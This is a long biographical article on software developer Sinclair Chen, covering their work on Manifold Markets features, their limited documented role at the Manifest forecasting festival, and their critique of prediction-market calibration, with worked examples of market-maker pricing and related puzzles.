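# Sinclair Chen: work at Manifold Markets and part in the Manifest conference

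## Manifold, and how Sinclair Chen came to it

Sinclair Chen is a software developer who worked on the early product of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. They had left by March 2025, when Manifold told its investors that "a former Manifold dev" now ran the dating site Manifold.Love. The company had spun out the site and kept a 10% stake.

Sinclair's work is of interest mainly because of how people use the site. Users turn arguments about elections, science or AI into public probabilities, and some work close to the subjects they bet on. The same letter lists staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the active users, and sets out a plan to make Manifold the leading place for AI forecasting. Sinclair built parts of the site and discussed its problems publicly on LessWrong, the home forum of the rationalist community (a loose circle of people who study how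 to reason and decide better), and on the EA Forum, where followers of effective altruism (EA) discuss how to do the most good. Those posts and comments make up most of the record. Few other people have written about Sinclair, so some of the dates are inferred.

### How a market works

In a prediction market, people trade on whether an event will happen, and anyone can read the price as a probability. An early about page from Manifold Markets, as the company then called itself, gives a simple example. If one person bets $70 that the Democrats will win an election and another bets $30 that they won't, the bets imply a 70% chance of a Democratic win. Someone who thinks 70% is wrong has a reason to bet, and their bet changes the probability.

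Manifold's version uses mana, a play currency that users cannot turn into cash. The rules have changed over the years. In 2022, a new user started with M$500 and paid M$50 to open a market, according to the EA Forum's guide to the site.

Suppose a student opens a market on the question "Will I hand in my thesis by 1 June?" The M$50 fills a liquidity pool, a stock of shares that others can trade against. One YES share and one NO share are always worth M$1 together, as Manifold's *Market details* explains, so the pool starts with 50 of each and the price starts at 50%. An automated market maker then quotes a price to anyone who wants to bet. In the simplest form of the formula, it keeps the number of YES shares times the number of NO shares constant, here at 2,500.

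A friend bets M$10 on YES. The money becomes 10 YES and 10 NO shares, which bring the pool to 60 of each, and the friend takes out YES shares until the product is back at 2,500. That comes to 18.3 shares, with 41.7 left in the pool. The price of YES is the pool's NO shares divided by all its shares, so it has risen to 59%. Now the student's supervisor, who has seen the draft, bets M$10 on NO. NO has become the cheaper side, so the same stake buys 21.6 shares, and the price drops to 48%. On 1 June the student resolves the market. If the answer is YES, the friend collects M$18.3 and the supervisor gets nothing; if it is NO, the supervisor collects M$21.6. (These sums leave out fees.)

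Before adopting this formula, Manifold used a system that its early about page calls "dynamic pari-mutuel". A winner's payout depended on the final size of the pool, so bettors didn't know when they bet what a win would pay. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / manifoldmarkets/manifold issues and pull requests*, a public list of proposed changes to the company's code, shows that the team was preparing in spring 2022 to switch to the newer kind of market maker.

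Congdon (2022) points out in *Manifold Markets* that an automated market maker lets people bet without finding someone to take the other side, because they can always trade against the pool. This matters a great deal on a site where many questions interest only a few people.

The design is odd in that the student who wrote the question also decides the answer, and could settle it by finishing the thesis or not. Congdon gives the example of a market on whether 1 will equal 1 on a given date. Only the damage to their reputation stops its creator from resolving it NO, so even a bet on YES depends on the creator's honesty. The founders conceded in their launch post that a creator can be dishonest and that a trader who disagrees has no recourse. They accepted the risk because letting creators decide allowed people to ask questions that no neutral judge could settle, such as whether a person will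 enjoy moving to Miami. They also expected traders to drift towards creators with good judgment, who at first earned 2% of traders' profits.

### The company

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021. In TIME's February 2024 article *Looking for Love?*, the three come across as wanting to start a company and puzzled that an idea so many people praised had so few users. In *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*, written under the name akrolsmir, Austin Chen recalls also dreaming of futarchy, the proposal that societies should use prediction markets to make decisions. By the time he left, he thought the site had found a humbler niche as a fun game for betting on the news.

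The founders had launched consumer startups before, and Manifold Markets listed Google and the trading firm Susquehanna among their past employers. They had no background in prediction markets. But James Grugett says in the launch post that they pitched user-created markets in a grant proposal to Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, which many rationalists read, "and somehow we won!" TIME reports that venture capitalists and charitable grantmakers also put in money. Manifold launched publicly after about two months of building.

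James Grugett objected that a small team chose every question on the existing sites. Borrowing a comparison from Alexander, he likened this to a Twitter where users had to email the chief executive and persuade him that a comment was good before it could be posted. Manifold would let anyone ask a question, and because it used play money, newcomers wouldn't need to take out a credit card. The obvious worry was that people might not forecast well without real money at stake. TIME cites figures published by Manifold in which its markets on the 2022 US midterm elections beat the site Election Betting Odds and came in only slightly behind the polling site 538. This is limited evidence, since it covers one election and the company chose the comparison.

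The early users came largely from the circles that had supplied the grant. TIME describes many of them as members of a very online rationalist subculture who know each other, and says nearly all of the 1,747 people then on Manifold.Love were rationalists, effective altruists or people close to those groups. Manifold also courted them. It posted its launch on the EA Forum, where one reader liked the site but found the introduction "isn't very EA-Forum-ish", and a few months later it wrote there that it loved working with EAs. The users were never quite uniform, though, and Manifold also boasted in the launch post of the writers Richard Hanania and James Medlock.

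### Sinclair's way in

TIME reports that Sinclair is Austin Chen's sibling and that in 2022 they opened a Manifold market on a question about Austin's private life. Sinclair and another sibling, Alex, bet NO, while Austin bet YES and won.

Sinclair Chen may have been trying out Manifold before the public could. The launch post thanks friends and family, by first name only, for their encouragement while "putting up with our crappy prototypes", and one of the names is Sinclair. It is a fairly safe inference that this is Sinclair Chen, because the name is uncommon and a co-founder is in the family.

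In a LessWrong note headed "Ways I've followed math off a cliff", Sinclair tells two short stories, both at their own expense, about their working life before that. In one, Sinclair had allowed about a month for a first real job search but took the best offer in hand after a little more than a week. They justified this with the secretary problem, a well-known puzzle in probability. An employer who wants the single best candidate interviews people in random order, can tell only how each one ranks against those already seen, and must hire or reject each on the spot. The optimal strategy is to reject roughly the first 37%, however good they are, and then hire the next candidate who is better than all of those.

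The figure comes from a short calculation. Say there are n candidates and the employer rejects the first r. The best candidate is equally likely to be in any position i, so each position has a chance of 1/n. If i comes after r, the employer gets as far as that candidate only when nobody in between has beaten the rejected group, which happens when the best of the first i − 1 candidates was among the first r. The chance of that is r/(i − 1). Adding up all the positions after r gives a total chance of success of

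(r/n) × [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)].

For large n, this is close to −x ln x, where x = r/n is the share rejected. It peaks at x = 1/e, or about 0.37, and the peak value is also 1/e, so even a perfect player misses the best candidate nearly two times in three.

Thirty-seven percent of a month is about eleven days, so the timing roughly fits. Sinclair later objected that the puzzle assumes a chooser who knows only which candidate is better, while a job seeker knows far more. They should have put a price on the things they wanted, such as mentorship and the chance to do many kinds of work, and judged each offer against the range of jobs they could expect to find. Sinclair does not mention a second mismatch. In the puzzle, the employer reaches the 37% mark and starts looking for someone better than everyone so far, and can no longer hire the earlier candidates. Sinclair took the best offer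 they already had, which the puzzle rules out. By their account, the job turned out fine even though the reasoning was bad.

They stayed too long in the next job after losing hope in the product, and attributed both choices to following the path of low resistance. Sinclair names neither employer. Both jobs probably came before Manifold, since Sinclair already works there in other notes from the same series. In one of those notes, Sinclair praises life as a founder or early employee because building something for users is a real test of whether a person is right.

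The note about maths also describes a LessWrong meetup that Sinclair attended. Sinclair had been using the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet, in a case it did not suit. Someone at the meetup said they doubted it was the right model, but Sinclair ignored the comment.

Sinclair seems to have encountered rationalist ideas before Manifold. In one of their earliest LessWrong comments, written before their first post about the company, they answered an exercise on goal factoring, the habit of breaking a plan into the separate goals it serves and looking for a better way to reach each one. They listed ten uses for it that they would not normally think of. Most are domestic, like shopping lists and decluttering, but one is to write a business plan by having the intended customers factor their own problem. At some point Sinclair also drafted a poem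 for the secular solstice, a winter gathering that rationalists hold.

Sinclair, who knew both the San Francisco and Berkeley scenes, compared them on LessWrong. In their view, Berkeley and Oakland have more "deep rationalists", but San Francisco has enough to count as a community, plus the employees of the big AI companies, many of whom know LessWrong. They also find the people outside the movement in San Francisco sharper and more ambitious. They recommend San Francisco to anyone who just wants clever company, and say the South Bay has lost almost everyone interesting.

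Sinclair has reservations about both LessWrong and EA. They have complained that LessWrong posts are too long for busy people and slow readers, and wondered why anyone would write there when Hacker News, a technology forum, has a similar and larger audience. Sinclair's friends were on LessWrong and people there spoke their "local dialect", but they thought the dialect encouraged bad habits. In a half-joking note in capitals, Sinclair claimed to be a good person, though not in the EA sense, and probably closer to an egoist who hopes to do good as a side effect of having fun.

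### When the job began

No public source gives a hiring date, and neither sibling seems to have explained how the job came about. The early about page lists only the three founders as the team, so Sinclair was not there from the start.

A GitHub account named "sipec" proposed two small fixes to the site, probably between 8 March and 19 April 2022. One removed the resize handles from text boxes. GitHub numbers proposals in order, and changes with nearby numbers have those dates in the copy of the code that Manifold Markets (2022) published. The account is almost certainly Sinclair's, because it also opened the proposal *Send M$ to Charity & txns* (2022), and the finished version of that change, dated 29 April, lists Sinclair Chen as author, with Austin Chen and James Grugett as co-authors.

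That is the firmest early date for Sinclair's work, but it does not establish employment. In its post announcing the charity feature, Manifold Markets thanked Sinclair and Sam Harsimony for leading the effort but did not say whether either was on staff. The company also announced there that its code was now open to outside contributors, which the *Forecasting Newsletter* (2022) reported in its April issue. Sinclair's first fixes seem to slightly predate that announcement, which would suggest inside access, but Sinclair, as a founder's sibling, could have had that without a contract.

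Sinclair was still contributing code on 17 June. In a comment on the EA Forum, Sinclair recommends Mexico City after a recent Manifold offsite there and mentions the expats "we didn't speak to much", which suggests that Sinclair attended. If the offsite was part of "Mexifold", a two-week gathering that the company held some time before September 2022, Sinclair was travelling with the team by that summer.

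On 2 September they posted a forecasting tournament on the EA Forum about who would win the Cause Exploration Prize, an essay contest on new problems for philanthropy. After the contest ended, they wrote that "we just released a similar tournament", this one about which projects would be funded by Clearer Thinking, a website that teaches better reasoning. Sinclair was by then speaking for the company, so the job must have begun by about September 2022. Based on the charity feature, the best guess is April or May.

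## What Sinclair Chen did at Manifold

The only job title on record for Sinclair is developer, which appears in the notes to a summer 2023 episode of the Market Manipulation Podcast. The two hosts recorded the episode at Manifold's office. Sinclair and James Grugett shared a segment of under three minutes for "hot takes". Elsewhere in the episode, the hosts asked why Manifold employees sometimes write bad rules for settling their questions.

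Sinclair had left Manifold by March 2025. No public source gives the exact date or reports a return, so they probably do not work there in 2026. In a LessWrong comment from their time at the company, Sinclair wrote "I love working at manifold tho", and added that if they ever left, they would probably start a company or do something else ambitious.

The code history credits Sinclair by name with the charity feature. Most of what we know about the rest of their work comes from asides on LessWrong, where they mentioned what Manifold had tried while arguing about other websites. They wrote "I" for some jobs and "we" for others, which is the best guide to which work was theirs and which was the team's.

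### Reviews of market creators

Market creators on Manifold can bet on the questions they settle. James Grugett recalled on the EA Forum that nearly everyone who heard this plan early on thought it was crazy, including partners at the startup accelerator Y Combinator. He still considers the freedom to ask anything without a moderator's approval a big part of the site's success.

A LessWrong user thought it was a really bad idea to ignore norms that financial markets had developed over centuries. In that thread, Sinclair wrote: "I added the reviews feature on July 12." The year must be 2023, because in a letter to investors that summer Manifold listed user reviews and reliability ratings among its new features.

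Reviews let traders rate how a creator resolved a market, so that other people can check the ratings before betting on the creator's next question. They don't help a trader who has just lost mana to a false resolution, but they are meant to discourage false resolutions because creators may want a good reputation later. According to an April 2026 copy of Manifold's FAQ, reputable creators will get more followers and more activity on their questions.

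Reviews deter a creator from cheating only if their reputation is worth more to them than what they would gain. Under the launch terms, creators earned 2% of traders' profits. A creator who gains M100 by resolving a market falsely would lose more than that in fees only if the lie drove away traders who would have made over M5,000 in profits on the creator's markets. Creators with large followings have that much to lose, but new ones don't, so reviews work best on the people who were already least likely to cheat.

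The timing was lucky. Within weeks, the internet was arguing over LK-99, a material that its discoverers said was a superconductor at room temperature, and Manifold had markets on it ready. The investor letter reports 277,000 unique visitors in 30 days and a peak of 3,500 daily users. Few of the newcomers can have known which creators to trust. (Sinclair was as excited as anyone. After asking LessWrong whether others were "super hyped about superconductors", they told themselves to get back to real work in the morning.)

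Even with the feature, traders had to check that a market's rules were clear and that its creator was fit to judge it, according to a February 2024 review on the blog Bayesian Investor. The reviewer, who traded on the site, wasn't much bothered by this. Other prediction markets employed judges, which probably limited how many questions they could offer, and they had never handled disputes well enough to make the reviewer keener to trade there.

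In the same comment as the July date, Sinclair also said "we" had been thinking about letting creators name someone else as judge, which some already did informally. This would address the conflict of interest more directly than reviews do, since the judge need not have a bet in the market. According to the 2026 FAQ, the market's creator still makes the decision.

### When staff step in

The founders had warned at launch that a trader who disagreed with a resolution had no recourse. By the time of Sinclair's comment, members of the Manifold team and moderators they appointed could overturn a resolution, although as far as Sinclair remembered they did so only in extreme cases. Sinclair claimed no special part in setting up this power.

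In the thesis market, a friend bet M10 on YES and the supervisor bet M10 on NO. The student resolves it YES although the thesis is unfinished. Moderators could change the answer to NO, in which case the supervisor collects M21.6 and the friend gets nothing. They could also cancel the market, which returns M10 to each. But cancelling takes back the profit of anyone who sold their shares early, and if they have already spent it, their balance goes below zero.

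Manifold says it will intervene over abuse, wrong resolutions and technical failures, and otherwise defers to the creator's judgment. This safeguard is strongest for questions with a public answer. On personal questions, moderators know less than the creator, so traders have to rely mostly on the creator's past record.

### Markets inside forum posts

Manifold's early users argued on LessWrong and the EA Forum but had to go to another site to bet on what they were arguing about. In 2022, the company set out to change that, and before September it announced on the EA Forum that people could embed its markets on various sites, including the forum itself.

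Sinclair wrote the announcement for LessWrong, *View and bet in Manifold prediction markets on Lesswrong*. Hovering over a link to a market shows a small preview of it. Writers can also embed a market in a post or comment, where readers logged in to Manifold can bet on a yes/no question without leaving the page. Readers can then see the traders' estimate next to the author's argument instead of relying on the author's word for how likely something is, and anyone who thinks the estimate is wrong can move it by betting.

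It isn't clear who wrote the code. The LessWrong post appeared under Sinclair's name, but the company's announcement uses "we", and changing the forum presumably required help from the people who run it. LessWrong later added market probabilities to the page for its yearly review of old posts. Sinclair wasn't involved in that, and wrote that they hadn't known the LessWrong team was working on it and that it was "super cool".

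### Every option costs attention

Sinclair's clearest statement about design came out of a complaint that LessWrong posts are too long. Another user suggested adding an optional summary box to the post editor. Sinclair thought this was a bad design that few people would use. They argued that an option takes some attention from everyone who sees it, even if few people need it, and that developers have to keep it working.

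It's easy to underestimate how much time an optional box takes up, because each person loses so little. If 1,000 writers each spend two seconds deciding to ignore it, they lose about 33 minutes in total. If ten others fill it in, the box is worth having only if each of them (or their readers) gains more than three minutes, and that doesn't count any work by developers.

Sinclair's example was Posts, Manifold's feature for longer writing. It required a subtitle, probably because one page listed all the posts with a short blurb for each. The developer who built it had since left. One user typed "why is this a requirement" into the subtitle box. Sinclair removed the box and had the site use the first few lines of the post as the blurb. They were also considering removing the blurbs to make the list more compact.

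This was Sinclair's own work, and it seems a clear improvement, since the list kept its previews and writers had one less thing to do. It is weaker as an argument against the LessWrong proposal, because Manifold's subtitle was compulsory, while writers could have left the summary box empty. Sinclair suggested instead showing writers how much of their post would appear in the preview when a reader hovers over a link, but then decided that even this was probably too much, though still better than the box.

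Sinclair also thought that most people would get lost in software with detailed settings, which LessWrong users tend to like. To Sinclair, good tools were simple and solved many problems. A LessWrong user called Dagon replied that users differ, and that most never touch the settings, but those who do often enjoy it and save time later. Sinclair, who had built four custom keyboards, agreed that customizing was enjoyable but not that it was efficient, because the keyboards were better than the one on their laptop but not ten times better. They thought that many people are hobbyists about something, but no rational person is one about everything, so a company should assume that its users are busy with some other hobby.

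The dispute is about whose convenience counts. Sinclair preferred to judge software by its average value weighted by users, and defended Reddit's redesign by arguing that the typical visitor would like it better even if heavy users did not. Sinclair also rejected the idea that outside investors ruin design. They loved Figma and Discord, which both took venture capital, but conceded that growth targets or a takeover can make a product worse, citing the dating site OkCupid. This standard was uncomfortable for Manifold because its early users were much like the LessWrong crowd who enjoy settings, while the company hoped to attract people who don't.

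The Manifold team built a way to bet on a phone by swiping right for YES and left for NO, as on dating apps. Sinclair recalled that it was "kinda fun and saw limited use", but the team dropped it because it took a lot of work to maintain. Sinclair brought it up in a discussion of simpler ways to trade, and doubted that numbers put people off, since plenty of people bet on sports despite very confusing odds. Sinclair says "we" built and dropped the interface, so it should be credited to the team.

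Manifold has not stayed especially simple since. The 2026 FAQ describes two kinds of loan and limit orders, which are filled only when the market reaches a price the trader has chosen. A trader's borrowing limit depends on which of four membership tiers they have. These features are useful to serious traders but would puzzle most newcomers.

### Whales vs minnows

The hardest episode in Sinclair's account began on a very good day for the company, when one customer spent more than $30,000 to bet in a market called "whales vs minnows". In gambling and games, a whale is someone who spends far more than everyone else, and minnows are the small players. The market was the biggest Manifold had ever had. Sinclair counted 2,200 comments, mostly people chanting for their team, and parts of the site went down for a while.

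The market was self-referential: its outcome depended on how people bet in it rather than on an outside event. Sinclair wrote that its design resembled a dollar auction and was meant to attract many traders. They also mentioned "spammy" calls to recruit minnows, which fits a contest between one side's money and the other side's number of traders.

In a dollar auction, people bid for a one-dollar bill and the highest bidder gets it, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Suppose bids rise by five cents at a time, and Ann has bid 90 cents and Ben 95. If Ann stops, she loses 90 cents. If she bids $1.00 and Ben stops, she breaks even, so raising could leave her 90 cents better off. Ben then stands to lose 95 cents and reasons the same way, and soon both are bidding more than a dollar.

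Stopping doesn't get easier later. When Ann has bid $2.00 and Ben $2.05, stopping costs her $2.00, while winning with a bid of $2.10 would cost her $1.10, which is still 90 cents less. Each raise adds ten cents to what she may lose and gives her a chance at the dollar, so it looks worthwhile whenever she thinks Ben is more than 10% likely to give up. Her earlier bids don't affect this calculation. Only the auctioneer clearly gains, by collecting both bids.

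In the whales vs minnows market, Manifold was in the auctioneer's position, because it sold the mana that a whale who was falling behind could buy to try to rescue everything they had already staked. TIME reported in February 2024 that a dollar bought 100 mana. At that rate, $30,000 buys M3 million, the total that 3,000 new users then received for signing up.

Sinclair had been worrying about the company's Series A, its first large round of venture capital, and now worried less. But they were tired, and this was not what they wanted. They opened the note with "Moderation is hard yo" and compared the affair to the long quarrel that LessWrong's readers had sat through the week before.

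The buyer, Isaac King, then began to lose and came to regret the purchase a lot. Manifold refunded most of the money and took back a matching amount of mana, which left King's account deeply negative. Sinclair reported this in a follow-up that began "Monetary policy is hard yo", and said the company was in effect bailing King out and "eating the mana inflation".

A refund became a question of money supply because it could leave extra mana in circulation. In a hypothetical example, a customer pays $10,000 for M1 million and loses all of it to other traders. The company then refunds $8,000 and deducts M800,000, leaving the customer with a balance of −M800,000. The other traders still hold the M1 million, so on paper the total has grown by only M200,000, which matches the $2,000 the company kept. But a negative balance takes mana out of circulation only if the customer pays it off, and someone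 who has just lost that much play money may quit instead. Until the balance is paid off, other people hold an extra M800,000 that isn't backed by any payment.

That mattered more at Manifold than it would on most gaming sites, because Manifold let users turn mana into charity donations at the same rate at which it sold mana. In the example, the winners could ask the company to give away $10,000 when it had kept only $2,000. Manifold could have avoided the problem by taking the mana back from the winners, but they had played by the rules, and traders would have learned that a big enough loser could undo a bet.

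The refund had a drawback too, because someone who can keep their winnings and get most of their money back after a loss is hardly gambling, and the next whale might expect the same treatment. The negative balance reduced this problem a little, since King presumably couldn't trade freely with it. Sinclair did not set out the arguments for and against the refund, or say who made the decision. They said they were somewhat glad that the "meme war" had mostly not reached LessWrong.

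Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* now lets staff and moderators make self-referential markets unranked, so they no longer count towards the site's leagues. It also tells creators not to exploit loopholes in their own markets. People can still run games like this one, but they have less standing to gain from winning.

### Manifold.Love and the real-money trial

Manifold.Love came out of the team's search in summer 2023 for more valuable uses of its markets. James Grugett had noticed that questions about dating were always popular and, according to TIME, decided to build a separate site for them. An early version opened in October 2023, and the team relaunched it on 10 February 2024.

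The site had profiles and likes, like any dating site, but users could also "ship" two other people, marking them as a likely match. For $100, a user could open a market on who they might go on a third date with. The site put the $100 into the market as mana, which gave people who knew the user a reason to bet on good matches. If the user didn't go on a third date with anyone within six months, they got the money back. Grugett also wanted the price to keep out people who weren't serious, because traders wouldn't study someone who had no intention of dating.

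Some of the site's 1,747 users cared little about the betting. One compared opening a market to the old "poke" on Facebook, a low-effort way to flirt. In the earlier version, anyone could open a market on any two users, and most of the activity she saw came from friends chiming in. Nathan Young, a forecasting consultant who used the site, took the odds seriously and wrote to someone traders had picked out for him. But he gave the site only a 2% to 5% chance of becoming a stable dating app for a larger community.

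TIME does not credit Sinclair with any part in building Manifold.Love. Sinclair wrote about the site on Substack. While working on the article, they asked LessWrong what had happened to reciprocity.io, an older matching site they wanted to link to. They had heard it ran on somebody's laptop and offered to help move it to something sturdier. The March 2025 letter to investors concerns who ran Manifold.Love after the company spun it out, and does not establish who wrote the original code.

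No source connects Sinclair with Manifold's trial of real-money betting either. The encyclopedia article *Manifold (prediction market)* dates the trial from September 2024 to 28 March 2025, and Sinclair had left the company before the trial ended.

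## What the record shows about Manifest

Manifest is a yearly forecasting festival in Berkeley that Manifold started in September 2023. The festival's own pages list other people as the organizers in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and mention Sinclair only in the 2024 schedule, as the host of an hour of karaoke. People sometimes describe Sinclair as an organizer of Manifest, but these pages don't support that.

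The description probably arose because Manifold hosted the festival, Sinclair worked there, and their sibling Austin Chen helped run it or advised on it in each of those three years. Manifest also invites its guests to put on events, so many people have contributed to the programme without organizing anything bigger than their own session.

### The organizers, year by year

The festival began with a meetup on 6 May 2023 at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue. In Manifold's first-person notes, *The recipe for a festival with a median score of 10/10*, the writer, evidently Austin, recalls thinking that a conference would "probably be pretty easy". He recruited Saul Munn, then a college freshman, after two video calls. Until about a month before the festival, only the two of them were planning it, both in their spare time. David Chee, who worked on product and marketing at Manifold, joined them once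 the event outgrew the original idea, and Austin counts all three as co-organizers. He also credits Rachel Shu, who did the video work, and Brooke Bowman, head of another festival, Vibecamp, who dealt with attendees and filled in when things got busy.

This suggests that Sinclair did not have a large part in organizing Manifest. If they had shared in the early planning, Austin's account of who was doing it would be wrong. They could have joined in the last month, as Chee may have done, but Austin credited even the videographer and would probably have mentioned a sibling who did a large share of the work. Sinclair may still have done smaller jobs, which Austin might have left out of his rough bullet-point notes.

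Sinclair probably attended that year. Manifold's announcement of the festival on the EA Forum listed "the whole Manifold team" first among the speakers and special guests, and offered free tickets to employees of forecasting organizations. Sinclair was on the team in July, when they added the reviews feature. But the announcement was a promise made before the event, and it didn't mean that every employee would be billed as a guest. Manifest's *Special Guests* page lists only four people from the company, the three founders and Chee, followed by "and more".

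The best support for calling Sinclair an organizer is probably the Manifest 2023 website, which presents the hosts as "the team at Manifold". In that loose sense, every Manifold employee was an organizer, but most people will take the word to mean someone who booked the venue or invited the speakers.

The 2024 festival ran from 7 to 9 June. By then Manifold shared the hosting with Manifund, its affiliated charity, and the website of Manifest (2024) lists a team of three: Rachel Weinberg, Saul Munn and Austin Chen. That matches the account by Weinberg (2024), in *Manifesting Manifest*, of "a team of three running a 600-person event for the second time". (She herself had not been on the core team in 2023, when about 250 people came.)

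Weinberg's account describes what organizing involved. She wrote to attendees and speakers, ordered merchandise, found people to introduce the talks and rearranged the timetable. In the last week, the name badges hadn't arrived, the caterers were slow to reply and the guide for volunteers wasn't ready the day before training started. Weinberg also built the main website, and she wrote the scheduling app from scratch because she thought the alternatives were bad. One might have expected Sinclair, a developer, to do this programming.

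Once the festival opened, the three organizers handed nearly everything to other people, mostly volunteers. Weinberg thanks many of them by first name: six members of the venue's staff, two people who supported operations on the day, and fourteen volunteers. Sinclair isn't among those named. The list of volunteers ends with "many others who I just had less face time with", so Sinclair could still have helped in a small way, such as taking a shift at the registration desk. A larger role is very unlikely, since Weinberg worked closely with Austin and describes the core team at length.

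The Manifest (2025) website lists the organisers of the festival of 6 to 8 June 2025 as David Chee (head organiser) and Rachel, with no surname (lead organiser), and lists Austin Chen as advisor. Rachel could be Rachel Weinberg or Rachel Shu, since both had worked on earlier festivals. Sinclair had left Manifold by March 2025, so they would no longer have been helping as a member of staff.

The organizers of the 2026 festival, planned for 12 to 14 June, are harder to identify because Manifest's announcement does not list them all. Manifest posted it on LessWrong, and a user called Winter posted it on the EA Forum and asked would-be speakers to get in touch. Sinclair uses their own name on the EA Forum, and there is no sign that Winter's account is theirs.

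### How guests become hosts

Austin had learned from an earlier conference, Future Forum, that attendee-run sessions were "awesome", and he wanted to make them easy to hold at Manifest. In 2023, Manifest's *Schedule* page separated official main events from side events, which any attendee could sign up to host, with "talks, games, rap battles" as suggestions. By 2026 the organizers planned to release a timetable of rooms and slots that anyone could add a session to.

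Weinberg lists "all attendees should contribute" among the principles that Austin takes unusually seriously. Under this system, a session host picks a topic, writes a short description and shows up. The organizers handle the venue, food, tickets and schedule.

Manifest's published 2024 schedule has more than 150 entries, and the hosts seem to have written many of them themselves. One host, proposing a discussion in which people spend tokens to speak, warns "I have never tried this, it may be bad". Another, Brendan Hurst, is listed for more than a dozen rounds of a party game called Blood on the Clocktower. Hurst isn't on the team page either, so hosting sessions, even many of them, didn't make a guest an organizer.

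The organizers also appear on the schedule. Austin opened the festival, and all three led the closing ceremony. But it is the team page and Weinberg's account of their work that identify them as organizers, and neither mentions Sinclair.

Sinclair's entry, "Bet on Love: Karaoke!", runs from 8 to 9 PM in a room called Bayes Ground. The session was almost certainly on Friday 7 June, although the schedule lists it under Saturday. The schedule labels entries from 5 PM onwards with the following day, so a Friday-night Shabbat service is also listed under Saturday. In June, 5 PM in California is midnight in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so the website probably took the day from UTC and the hour from California time.

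The slot was not prominent, since the festival's opening party, a live podcast interview with Stephen Grugett and a poker table all started at the same time. The entry does not mark the karaoke as an official event or as one that Sinclair added, though it looks much more like one that Sinclair added. Another guest, Ian Phillips, held a karaoke competition with betting in the same room the next night.

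### Bet on Love

The session took its name from a musical dating show that Manifold had sponsored four months earlier. The show played for one night, 10 February 2024, at the Brava Theater Center in San Francisco, the same day Manifold relaunched its dating site. Contestants competed in physical, social and intellectual challenges for a date with Aella, a sex researcher and writer, while the audience bet mana on what would happen and could create their own markets.

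The betting was meant to affect the plot. In the casting call, The Classics Department's *Bet on Love Call for Contestants*, the producers said the audience would be able to "bet on and influence the outcome of the show". They expected 350 people in the theatre and thousands more watching online. As in the whales vs minnows market, people could help bring about the result they had bet mana on.

The Classics Department, an arts collective, says Morgane Ciot and Alice Maynwaring led the team behind the show, with contributions from Tom Low, Duncan Horst, Tim Blais and Bashu. Brava Theater Center's page, *Bet on Love* (2024), credits the original music to Blais and Bashu and lists Horst as the master of ceremonies. Sinclair is not credited in either place. Both sets of credits were written before the performance, so they could have missed someone who joined late or did a small job backstage,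 but they cover the main creative roles.

Manifold seems mostly to have paid for the show. Alexander (2024), in *Mantic Monday 2/19/24*, called it a promotional event for Valentine's Day and thought the production was incredible, but warned that anyone who already disliked rationalists would dislike them more after seeing it. As he understood it, "someone from Manifold" had seen an earlier production by the group, liked it and hired them. He doesn't say who. It could as easily have been one of the founders or another colleague as Sinclair, and it isn't certain that Sinclair still worked there that February.

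The description of the karaoke session gives a small hint that Sinclair was a fan of the show, perhaps one who knew the performers, rather than a member of the production. It lists the best songs from the soundtrack, including "On the Market", "Blood Boy" and "Prophecy's End", and invites people to suggest other suitable songs. It adds that "if we're very very lucky" Horst or Blais might be persuaded to come by and reprise their original roles.

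Sinclair's hope was plausible, because both men were at the festival that day. Their own session, at 4:30 p.m., was a surreal musical talk show in which Horst played a Manifold chief executive who had travelled back from 2025 to promote sweepstakes. It isn't known whether they stayed to sing.

### Unlisted help

Sinclair Chen doesn't seem to have claimed the title of Manifest organizer. Their LessWrong profile line is only a link to their Manifold account. In the seven comments on their EA Forum profile, they mention a company trip, a forecasting tournament and a coworker, but not Manifest. This is weak evidence, since there are so few comments and the trip and tournament date from 2022, before the first Manifest.

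Chen may have hosted other sessions. Side events were open to everyone in 2023, and in 2025 the full schedule was in an app for ticket holders, while the public site showed only a preview. Hosting more sessions like the karaoke night would not change the answer about whether Chen helped organize the conference.

It is more plausible that Sinclair helped behind the scenes, because the team pages clearly don't list everyone who did the work. David Chee, a co-organizer in 2023 and head organizer in 2025, isn't on the 2024 team page, though the 2024 schedule lists Chee as host of a weekend-long poker tournament with six qualifying tables and a final. Sinclair could likewise have done a smaller job without being listed, particularly in 2023, when their employer was the sole host.

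No one has credited Sinclair with an organizing role. The sources support calling them a probable attendee in 2023 and the host of one scheduled session in 2024, but they should not be called an organizer unless someone who ran the festival confirms it.

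## Public views on prediction markets and AI

Sinclair Chen, who worked at Manifold Markets, openly criticized prediction markets. Chen's most technical complaint was that prices are too close to 50%.

### Prices too close to 50%

Sinclair noticed the problem on calibration.city, a website that compares market prices with outcomes. Its charts group markets by price and show what share of each group resolved YES. If prices are right, events priced at 20% happen 20% of the time, and the points lie on a diagonal line. On Manifold's chart, which left out silly markets and those with five traders or fewer, the points formed an S because unlikely events happened less often than their prices implied and likely events happened more often.

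Sinclair probably wrote this note in the second half of 2023, since it appears among their posts soon after their excitement about LK-99. They considered one innocent explanation, that markets still priced near 20% at the close are odd cases with unclear outcomes. But the S shape also appeared when markets were three-quarters of the way to closing, and in a forecasting tournament held by the think tank CSPI. CSPI's write-up reported the same pattern on the betting site PredictIt. Sinclair suggested three causes: the automated market maker is inefficient, traders have limited balances, and people chase better returns elsewhere.

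The thesis market shows how the market maker and small balances could affect the price. Its pool starts with 50 YES and 50 NO shares. To push the price up to p, a buyer must raise the number of NO shares to 50 × √(p/(1 − p)), paying M1 for each NO share added. Going from 50% to 55% costs about M5, from 90% to 95% costs M68, and from 95% to 99% costs M280, more than half of what a new user had in 2022. Pushing the price back down from 95% to 90% costs only M5. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) prove that, in general, each further share costs more than the last, and the cost approaches the full M1 that a winning share pays.

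Suppose YES costs M0.95 and the true chance is 99%. A share pays M0.99 on average, so the expected gain is 0.04/0.95, or about 4.2%. A trader who finds another market at 50% that should be at 60% can expect to gain 20% on the same money, and will leave the first price wrong. How much this matters depends on how long the market takes to resolve. Earning 4.2% every week for a year would multiply a stake more than eightfold, but 4.2% over two years is only about 2% a year.

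Sinclair's own charts showed that markets were better calibrated a quarter of the way through their life than at the close. This is evidence against tied-up money being the main cause, because prices should then be worst when the payout is far away.

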